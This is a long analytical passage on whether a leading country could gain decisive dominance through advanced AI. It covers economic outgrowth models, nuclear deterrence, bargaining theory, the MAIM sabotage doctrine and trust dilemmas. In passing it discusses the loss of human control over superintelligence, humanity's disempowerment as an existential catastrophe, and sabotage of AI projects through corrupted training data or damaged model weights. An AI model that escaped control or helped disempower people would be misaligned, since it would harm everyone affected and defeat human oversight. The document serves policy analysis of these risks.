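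American AI companies would also have commercial reasons to spread the technology abroad. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and AI is worth more when combined with them. In Davidson's example, American AI systems teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots then build the next generation, also in Germany. If several American companies compete for this business, the Germans may keep most of the gains.

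To prevent this, Washington would have to block some of its own companies' most profitable sales and accept lower output at home in return for a larger share of the world's output later. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led alliance that extends today's controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. In the other case, a small group takes over a country in a coup, then uses obedient AI to run the government and control what companies may sell.

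The economic route to dominance is less peaceful than it first looks, because a leader that simply lets its companies trade doesn't become dominant. The route requires either a deliberate policy of exclusion or a seizure of power at home. Exclusion also sets a precedent that could make the winning alliance unstable. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could prevent a second split, and that a single country wouldn't have the problem because its government could stop a breakaway.

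The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario project, thinks Davidson overestimates how much rivals could gain by copying the leader. In an exchange between the two, he argued that leaks, espionage and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers will still need months to work out how a new product functions, and by then the product will be obsolete. He added that spying will become harder as AI replaces the employees who might have leaked secrets.

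Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as invention, and that someone who copies a product starts with more clues than someone who invents it. It turned out that Davidson was imagining a follower with AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was imagining one with human engineers, or with AI that was months behind.

Davidson conceded that in a very rapid burst of software progress, a six-month lead might be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He and Kokotajlo still disagreed about the timing of industrial growth. If AI progress levels off while industry still has years of growth ahead, followers will get equally good AI and have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects AI progress and industrial growth to overlap, so that the leader has more than half of the useful physical capital before anyone else has comparable AI. Davidson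 doubts that physical capital could double in under three months so early on.

Kokotajlo's argument that the lead would last is strong on espionage but weaker on commercial sales. He agrees that the leader's companies would sell products abroad, but assumes that they would keep the best AI for themselves. A monopoly might well do that out of self-interest. Several competing companies probably wouldn't unless their government made them, so the argument again depends on Davidson's condition.

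Davidson also considers whether a monopoly could outgrow the rest of the world by itself. Suppose it has $1 trillion of physical capital, the rest of the world has about $400 trillion, and a competitor will match its AI in nine months. Its capital would need to double every month, reaching $512 trillion by the end of that period. He thinks this is possible but unlikely.

### RAND's model of when a lead lasts

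Economists who study the spread of technology usually expect early leads to fade. On this *diffusion* view, AGI may transform the economy, but rivals will invest in, imitate and adopt it, as they did with earlier technologies of similar breadth, and the only uncertainty is how long that will take. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND Corporation report, Sytsma (2026) built a model to find the conditions under which this view fails.

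A *decisive economic advantage*, as Sytsma defines it, exists when feedback within the economy makes an early lead keep widening until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. The model has a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (*x*), in how widely they use it (*z*), and in computing hardware. After the leader's initial head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change as follows:

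d*x*/d*t* = *λ*₁*x* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* + *λ*₂*z*

A negative *λ* means that a gap shrinks by itself as the follower copies and adopts. If *λ*₁ is −0.14, for instance, the gap in quality halves about every five years. The term *β* measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and *ρ* how much better AI leads to wider use. The lead fades only if both of these conditions hold:

*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ < 0  and  *λ*₁*λ*₂ > *βρ*

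The conditions for a lead to fade can fail in two ways. If better AI helps build better AI faster than the follower can copy it, *λ*₁ is positive. Because *λ*₂ is always negative in the model, the product of the two is then negative and the second condition fails. Sytsma calls this the intelligence-explosion case. The lead can also grow when both *λ*s are negative. If each is −0.2, their product is 0.04. The lead fades if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, because *βρ* is only 0.01, but it grows if both are 0.9, because *βρ* is 0.81. In that case, use improves the AI and improvement widens its use faster than the follower can catch up. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

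A shortage of chips or electricity slows the feedback loop that extends a lead in AI, since nobody can use AI without hardware to run it. A shortage can also protect the leader, who has more income to spend on data centers. If the leader reinvests enough, its advantage in hardware grows, and then so does its advantage in AI quality. Slow capital markets matter less, because they delay the growth of the income gap but can't reverse it.

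Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, each covering 20 years, and drew each unknown quantity at random from a wide range. The leader started 3 to 24 months ahead, and investment responded to this lead either quickly or slowly.

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but less than 100-fold by year 20 | Income gap reaches 100-fold by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
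| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. "Decisive" is a strong word for the middle group, where the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's after 20 years. A 100-fold gap requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for two decades.

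These percentages are shares of simulations, not probabilities. Sytsma drew *λ*₁ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62 percent of the draws were positive, which means an intelligence explosion in the model. There is no historical evidence for *β* and *ρ*, and Sytsma drew both between 0 and 1. Their average product is 0.25, more than twice the largest value that *λ*₁*λ*₂ can take in the model when both are negative. The ranges therefore favored divergence from the start.

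Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware, and only 2 came from the flywheel alone. Extreme dominance is therefore possible in the model without self-improving AI, but it is rare. The top of the range for *λ*₁ assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain in software speed after the follower copies it. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about the size of that fraction, and the simulation can't resolve their disagreement.

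Sytsma tested a response by the follower that begins once the leader's income is five times its own. A medium-strength campaign against the leader's technology, hardware and supply chains prevented the 100-fold gap in 68 percent of runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 percent with one. Earlier action worked better. The model assumes that followers do not increase their efforts to copy the leader as they fall further behind. If they did, Sytsma notes, the gap would be very large but finite instead of widening endlessly. The model also assumes that everyone keeps control of their AI, and so assumes the second premise.

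### Nuclear retaliation

Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage does not necessarily let the leader coerce other countries. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic resources, ten times the gap that Sytsma used to mark extreme dominance. Yet they have had little success in making North Korea do anything it strongly opposes, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told the podcast 80,000 Hours. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, have examined whether AI could end the protection that lets a much weaker state resist in this way.

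Nuclear deterrence rests on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of military dominance that AI might bring. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state can subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Under a "strategic monopoly", it can also defeat nuclear retaliation, which leaves its rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Under subnuclear dominance, China and Russia could still refuse demands that threatened their survival.

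An attacker could try to destroy every enemy weapon at once, stop the order to retaliate from getting through, or shoot down the missiles. A serious plan would probably combine all three.

**Submarines.** An attacker looking for missile submarines has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of surface wakes, and could direct fleets of underwater drones. The defender can use decoys that play recorded submarine noise, and can sabotage sensors the attacker places near its coast. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

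To be confident of destroying all of a country's submarines at sea, an attacker needs a near-perfect success rate against each one. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. To raise that to 99 percent, it needs a success rate of 99.9 percent against each. A single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

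**Mobile launchers.** Russia and China also keep nuclear missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. These trucks are a more promising target for AI, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Better analysis would shrink the area that an attacker had to bombard. But the defenses are cheap, and a country doesn't need advanced AI to hang netting over its roads, build decoy trucks or drive faster.

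A missile defense system has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track possibly hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect system would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

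**Command and control.** A cyberattack on nuclear command systems is the hardest possibility to assess. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI in an adversary's hands could create new threats to these systems, and that states still lack procedures for this danger like those the superpowers developed during the Cold War. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, so an intruder has many places to look for a weakness but would find it difficult to disable everything. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 meters underground. An attacker can't rehearse on the real network without seeming to start a war.

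Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack might therefore only give the attacker time to hunt for submarines and missile-carrying trucks.

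Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that nuclear deterrence will probably survive if AI advances gradually. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* cautions against speculating about AGI "wonder-weapons", such as a cyberattack that fully disarms an enemy, and notes that nobody can predict exactly what such a weapon would look like.

### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

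Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the obstacles to a disarming strike are mostly financial. If an enemy can add a missile for $1 million and each interceptor costs $10 million, the defender must spend at least ten times as much as the enemy to keep up. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford several enormous projects at once, while a rival without equally good AI would still pay the old prices for its countermeasures.

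He says the leader might build a large constellation of radar satellites to look for the wakes of moving submarines and for trucks on land. Satellites with lasers might detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 meters in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop missiles that survived the first strike. Precise low-yield warheads might reduce the death toll from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which could weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

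The figures support this argument less than Pimpale suggests. A tenfold saving would cut the cost of a $10 million interceptor to $1 million, which only matches the price of the missile. In his example the interceptor falls to $100,000, a hundredfold saving. He bases the expected savings partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and another 21 to 22 percent on administration. If AI eliminated both expenses but left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall by about half to two-thirds. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

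Some of that may be achievable. Pimpale notes that a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 even though its parts cost perhaps a few thousand, because most of the price covers research and testing. He also expects larger savings on military equipment than on commercial rockets. But the attacker needs interceptors, satellites and drones to all be cheap, and the defender can add decoys that cost less than any of them.

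Whether the strike has to be perfect is debated. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. American policymakers have long given more weight to *damage limitation*, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A government that holds this view might act on a partial advantage, or at least make bolder threats, well before it had a strategic monopoly.

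### The speed of adaptation

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months. If AI helps the attacker faster than the defender can develop countermeasures, the defender's deterrent is vulnerable until it catches up. Something similar happened on a smaller scale between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, the Navy could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal.

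The economic route depends on speed in much the same way. A six-month lead is worth little if economies double once a year, but a great deal if they double every month. Similarly, a six-month lead in finding submarines matters only if the other side takes longer than that to hide them. Both routes are therefore doubtful if AI improves gradually and more plausible if takeoff is very rapid, although factories, satellites and interceptors would still take time to build.

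A rival would see an attacker deploying thousands of new satellites and interceptors, and would have time to respond. It might not notice software that suddenly extracts more from data the attacker already had, so better intelligence analysis is more likely to produce a surprise. Pimpale's strategy depends mostly on large, visible projects. He argues that the rival would see them coming but could not afford to keep up, which would give it a reason to act before they were finished.

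Even if a leading state's AI located all of a rival's nuclear weapons, the state would have to trust that result before acting on it. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Acting on that claim would mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on a capability that nobody had been able to test. Political and moral limits also restrain stronger states. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, and it did not win its wars against North Vietnam or the Taliban despite its superior technology.

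Rivals may react to the fear of a disarming strike before anyone can carry one out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that even the impression that an adversary can locate nuclear forces could undermine deterrence. Horowitz (2026) judges that nuclear states are more likely to integrate AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed when they are not confident they could retaliate. A leader trying to gain a strategic monopoly would reduce its rivals' confidence that they could.

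## What rivals may do before dominance is complete

Before a country becomes dominant, there is a period when its rivals can still hurt it but expect that they soon won't be able to, so they may decide to act while they can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the mere possibility of a takeover could set off an intense security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the others feel less safe. The rising country would have to survive this period before it could impose order.

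### Why a bargain can fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a deal that would leave both better off. If two governments agree that one has a 70 percent chance of winning, they could divide what they are fighting over 70–30 and avoid the losses of war. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway, and concentrated on two reasons.

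One obstacle to compromise is that governments know things about their own strength that they can't safely reveal. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if his forces attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence, but it could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. Russia therefore kept refusing to compromise. A government with a secret AI capability would have a similar problem, since demonstrating the capability might help rivals find a defense.

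The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides are fully informed. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. The threat of later punishment, which often keeps people cooperating when they deal with each other repeatedly, doesn't work here because the victim would be dead.

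Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several apparently different kinds of war can start through the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that is about to become much stronger would be willing to make concessions to its rival to avoid an attack. But it can concede only so much at once, and by the time the remaining concessions are due, it will be strong enough to refuse them.

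### A worked example

Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 a year, and each values next year's prize at 90 percent of this year's. The whole stream of prizes is then worth 10 today. A war permanently destroys 20 percent of the prize, and the winner takes the rest, a stream worth 8 today.

The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 4.0 to it. It expects its chance to fall to 5 percent next year and stay there. The rising state can hand over all of this year's prize, worth 1, to keep the peace. How much it can credibly add from later years depends on how the two will bargain after the shift.

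If the rising state will then dictate terms, it will leave the declining state only what the declining state could expect from a war, which is 5 percent of 8, or 0.4. That is worth 0.36 today, so the best peaceful offer is worth 1 + 0.36 = 1.36. Powell's formula gives a higher figure because it assumes only that the rising state will never accept less than it could get by fighting, which is 95 percent of 8, or 7.6. That leaves at most 2.4 for the declining state, so the best offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16. Both offers are worth less than the 4.0 the declining state can expect from attacking, so it attacks.

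Peace lasts only if the declining state's chance of winning a war stays at or above about 42 percent if the rising state will dictate terms, or about 17 percent under Powell's assumption. The result is very different if war is more destructive.

| Value to the declining state | War destroys 20% | War destroys 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting now | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Best peaceful offer, if the rising state will dictate terms | 1.36 | 1.09 |
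| Best peaceful offer, by Powell's formula | 3.16 | 8.29 |

When war destroys 80 percent of the prize, the declining state doesn't fight, no matter how far its chances of winning fall, because this year's prize alone is worth as much to it as going to war.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same fall from 50 to 5 percent took six years, at 7.5 points a year, peace would be possible under either assumption. The declining state would still end up nearly helpless, but it would not gain by attacking in any single year. A slow rise could therefore lead to dominance without a war. Powell describes a related model by Fearon in which a state keeps giving up territory that makes its opponent stronger. The two never fight as long as each concession changes the odds only slightly.

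Some forecasters expect AI to cause a rapid shift in power. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori and colleagues predict what superpowers and middle powers would do if no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development. They argue that access to AI would overwhelmingly determine the outcome. In their view, once AI has automated most of the work that limits the pace of AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes decisive. A government that believed this would conclude that its position got worse with every month it waited.

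"Can only grow" is a strong claim, because it leaves little room for the copying that Davidson and Kokotajlo argued about. A rival with a large industrial base or a secure nuclear arsenal might also keep some bargaining power even with worse AI. But a rival acts on what it believes, so it could attack because of a wrong forecast.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. In Powell's model, acceleration helps only if it keeps the two sides close together, and it makes war more likely if it widens the gap between them.

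### Nuclear war and cheap sabotage

The table's last column roughly describes the position of nuclear powers. As long as the declining state's arsenal could survive an attack, a war would destroy most of what the two sides want, so even a state that expects to become subordinate has reason not to start one.

A government might sabotage a rival's AI project even though it would never start a nuclear war deliberately, because successful sabotage does far less damage than war. Suppose the declining state could launch a cyberattack that has an even chance of stopping its rival's project and otherwise leads to a nuclear war. If the attack works, the balance of power stays even and the state keeps half the prize, worth 5.0. A nuclear war is worth 1.0, so the attack is worth 3.0 on average, while submission to a state that will dictate terms is worth 1.09.

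The example understates how bad nuclear war would be, because it counts only the lost prize. A leader who rated nuclear war at −50 would accept only about a 7 percent risk of it. Such a leader would still find some sabotage attractive, especially if they thought nobody would trace it.

Governments have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, but Stuxnet, a computer worm, did damage Iran's nuclear facilities. These few cases fit the distinction between high-risk war and low-risk sabotage. They also suggest that leaders can accept a shift in power that seemed intolerable beforehand, as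 the United States did when China acquired nuclear weapons.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, present a theory of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, no state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI because each knows its rivals would disable the project. They argue that this is already the situation between the leading AI powers.

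Rivals have reason to act whether or not they expect the project to succeed. If it produces a superintelligence that its makers control, its rivals are at their mercy. If the makers lose control, everyone is in danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors set out a ladder of responses:

- Espionage, to learn what the project is doing.
- Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt training data, damage the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or make chips fail more often.
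- Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
- Physical attacks on the same targets.
- Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think data center defenses would be inadequate. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and even a finished bunker would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

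A US advisory commission has recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue against such plans for national dominance. They say that satellites would easily see the program's facility, that many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build data centers away from cities, and develop cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles. They also want states not to fortify data centers. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that both would stay vulnerable to retaliation. Inspections would help states avoid attacking ordinary commercial services by mistake.

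MAIM depends on states being able to tell when a rival is close to dominance, which is harder than detecting a missile launch. Satellites can show how large a data center is, but not which algorithms it is running. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to fill the gap. They write that a spy could get into most AI companies using only one unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software. But a state planning to seize dominance would tighten its security first. A rival might also learn of the decisive step too late if that step is a better algorithm that runs on existing chips.

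States also have to recognize the same danger. Amadori and colleagues note that some governments may treat AI as a winner-take-all contest while others treat it as an ordinary industrial race that needs no special coordination. A government that sees only an ordinary race could cross a rival's red line without knowing it existed. Any rival can attack a project it considers an unacceptable risk, so the most nervous rival effectively decides what everyone else may build.

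A secret attack is less likely to provoke retaliation than an open one, but it is also a weaker deterrent. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may blame a bug when a rival has corrupted its data. In that case the attack delays the project, but the victim learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate.

Sabotage is a more believable threat than nuclear war because it destroys less, but for the same reason it tempts both sides to use it early. In Powell's analysis, every peaceful division becomes unstable when the advantage of striking first is large enough relative to the damage from fighting. If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, this happens when attacking, instead of being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If fighting destroys only 1 percent, an advantage of about one point is enough. Fear of retaliation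 might still restrain both sides, since a country that loses a data center would still have its hackers and missiles.

Even successful sabotage may only delay a rival's project, because the victim can rebuild. States would have to watch each other and stay ready to attack for as long as superintelligence remained possible, and that burden could itself become a reason for war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections, which could then replace that threat.

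### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. The assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. If these assumptions hold, they argue, a race risks a war between great powers, a loss of control over the AI, and the end of democracy in the country that wins.

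They also argue that the assumption of a decisive advantage makes the other dangers worse. Such an advantage would require a very rapid jump in capability, which would leave developers the least time to work out how to control the system and, in Powell's model, give a declining state the most reason to attack.

Secrecy may stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the leader's research, but it then gives them more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman think a race could avoid a serious risk of war only if the leader's rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how close the leader was, or believed that they might still win. Rivals who didn't understand would not be racing, so there would be no need to beat them. It would be difficult to hide a project that needed so much electricity and so many chips and researchers. And if the race were close enough for both sides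 to think they might win, the leader would have no time to spend on safety.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game called Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games held over four years and found that AI races were destabilizing. According to Katzke and Futerman, the states that fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict. The games show that people put in this position often see a reason to attack, but the games are weaker evidence of how real leaders would act, because real leaders would risk their own lives and countries.

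Supporters of a race often call the situation a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman call it a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice for any state that sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will also hold back. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better by racing even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

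They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But another of their examples requires much more trust. In it, an American government believes that it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, it will build, because a 10 percent risk of losing control is better than a 20 percent risk of Chinese dominance. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too.

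Whether the race is a trust dilemma thus depends on how each government rates its chances of winning safely. In the earlier model of the dispute with Tegmark, the race is a trust dilemma if the chance of keeping control is below 60 percent and a prisoner's dilemma if it is above that.

Another objection is that Katzke and Futerman mix the interests of citizens with those of states. They count the end of American democracy as a drawback of winning, because whoever controlled the superintelligence could stage a coup. But the state would survive a coup, and survival is what states want in their theory. Its citizens would be worse off, while the officials or executives in charge of the project might benefit. The drawback also wouldn't apply to the Chinese Communist Party, which doesn't govern a liberal democracy.

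Powell shows how a split of this kind can cause a war. Suppose a government has a 50 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of the prize. Its chance of staying in office is 50 percent in peacetime and 90 percent if it fights and wins. Whoever holds office must give the domestic opposition 10 percent of the country's share. The government would demand at least 66 percent of the prize to keep the peace, but its rival would rather fight than concede more than 60 percent. If each country had a single interest, any division that gave each between 40 and 60 percent would keep the peace.

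The objection removes one of the three dangers, at least for the people who make the decision. Nuclear war and a loss of control would still threaten leaders along with everyone else. If those risks are large enough, Katzke and Futerman's argument still holds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman) and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) both reject a race for dominance, but they disagree about how to prevent one. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a treaty is useless without the threat of force, because militaries want exactly the capabilities it would ban. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that rational governments would need little enforcement, because each would want to keep the agreement as long as it believed the others were keeping it. That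 is true in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma the threat of force is necessary, because each government would gain by breaking the agreement even if the others kept it.

### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

A leader that wants dominance without a fight could offer its rivals money, promises or openness. Aschenbrenner's plan combines shared benefits with a promise of non-interference. Such an offer would have to remain credible after the leader no longer needed its rivals' consent.

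**Shared benefits.** In the worked example, the declining state will keep the peace if it receives all of this year's prize and is certain of at least one-third of every later prize. Superintelligence could make a much smaller share of later prizes sufficient. If peaceful development made those prizes ten times as large, and a war would prevent that growth, about 3 percent would be enough.

This is the best argument for reassurance, because a leader that rich could satisfy everyone while giving up little. But it could still choose not to share. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that other countries can normally punish a state that breaks a treaty by refusing to trade or cooperate with it. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would by definition be beyond such punishment. Other countries can be certain of a share only if the leader gives them something it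 can't take back. Copies of its best models, or enough chips to run them, might qualify, but handing them over would also reduce its lead.

**Guarantees of sovereignty.** A promise not to interfere has the same weakness. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to their survival. A guarantee is more believable if the weaker state can still defend itself. The leader could, for example, agree not to build large missile defenses or submarine-tracking systems, and let its rivals inspect its factories. The rivals would then keep their nuclear deterrent, and the leader would give up the strategic monopoly that complete dominance requires.

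*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests two technical solutions. One is reliable lie detection, which could show whether leaders mean to keep their promises, but not whether they will change their minds or what their successors will do. The other is a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country disempower others. This would constrain that country, but rivals would have to confirm that the system they inspected was the one in use, that no other version existed, and that its owners could not retrain it.

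**Verification.** Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a country's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements work best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones and the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could meet both, because building it would require the very largest data centers, which a country could keep separate from its military computers.

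They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to train such a system across many small sites or with far fewer chips. Inspections could also come too late. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that foreign governments did not inspect the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program until two years after a defector revealed it. A lead of a few months in AI could become decisive in much less time.

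Openness may also increase the risk of war. Powell uses Britain in the 1930s to show that learning more about an opponent does not always make a deal easier. At first, British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that nothing they could accept would satisfy him. Similarly, an inspection might reveal that a rival is closer to superintelligence than anyone thought.

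Verification can help states keep an agreement not to seek dominance, because each side can still punish the other for cheating. It can't enforce a promise about how a state will behave once it is dominant, because by then nobody will be able to act on what inspectors report.

### One author's guesses

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* estimates about a 17 percent chance of a unipolar outcome, in which one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. It gives a 25 percent chance to a multipolar outcome, in which no nation holds such an advantage for the rest of the century. The remaining 58 percent goes to existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or disempowered.

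These are one person's guesses, and the author derives them from other guesses.

| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| Multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The author expects attempts at dominance to be more dangerous because they require speed and secrecy, which leave little room for safety work. On these figures, failed attempts at dominance account for six-sevenths of the risk of catastrophe. If half of such attempts ended well instead of a quarter, the probability of the unipolar outcome would rise to 33 percent and that of catastrophe would fall to about 42 percent.

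A global nuclear war doesn't count as an existential catastrophe in these estimates. The author thinks it might set civilization back by decades or centuries, after which people would probably face the same choice again. The estimates therefore don't measure the chance of reaching dominance without a major war.

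## What theories of hegemony and unipolarity predict

Theories of hegemony and unipolarity describe how the world might work if one state came through the dangerous period far stronger than every other country, but other governments still existed. Scholars developed these theories mostly from two cases, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States since 1945. Neither country had the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner expects AI to bring, so some of the theories depend on limits to power that AI might remove.

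### Why one state might pay for order

According to *hegemonic stability theory*, an open world economy works best when one dominant state manages it. Christopher Layne, a political scientist who doubts that American dominance can last, describes that state's role as providing a reliable currency, lending to others in a crisis, buying their goods when nobody else will, and making and enforcing the rules. In some versions of the theory, the dominant state also provides security, because trade needs calm regions and safe shipping lanes.

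The economist Charles Kindleberger developed the idea to explain the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump was so deep and long because Britain could no longer do these jobs and the United States was not yet willing to. The United States raised tariffs in 1930, and other countries retaliated. By early 1933, the value of world trade had fallen to about a third of its 1929 level.

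An open world economy is hard to pay for because it is a *public good*, something a country can enjoy without contributing to it. Every government is tempted to leave the cost to others. A very large state may pay anyway, because so much of the benefit comes back to it. Let *B* be what the order is worth to the whole world each year, *C* the cost of maintaining it, and *s* the leader's share of the benefit. The leader will pay the entire bill if

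*s* × *B* > *C*

Suppose an international order is worth 100 to all states combined and costs 20 to maintain. A state that receives 40 percent of the benefit comes out 20 ahead even if it pays the full cost. If no state receives more than 15 percent, none will pay for the order alone, even though it is worth five times what it costs.

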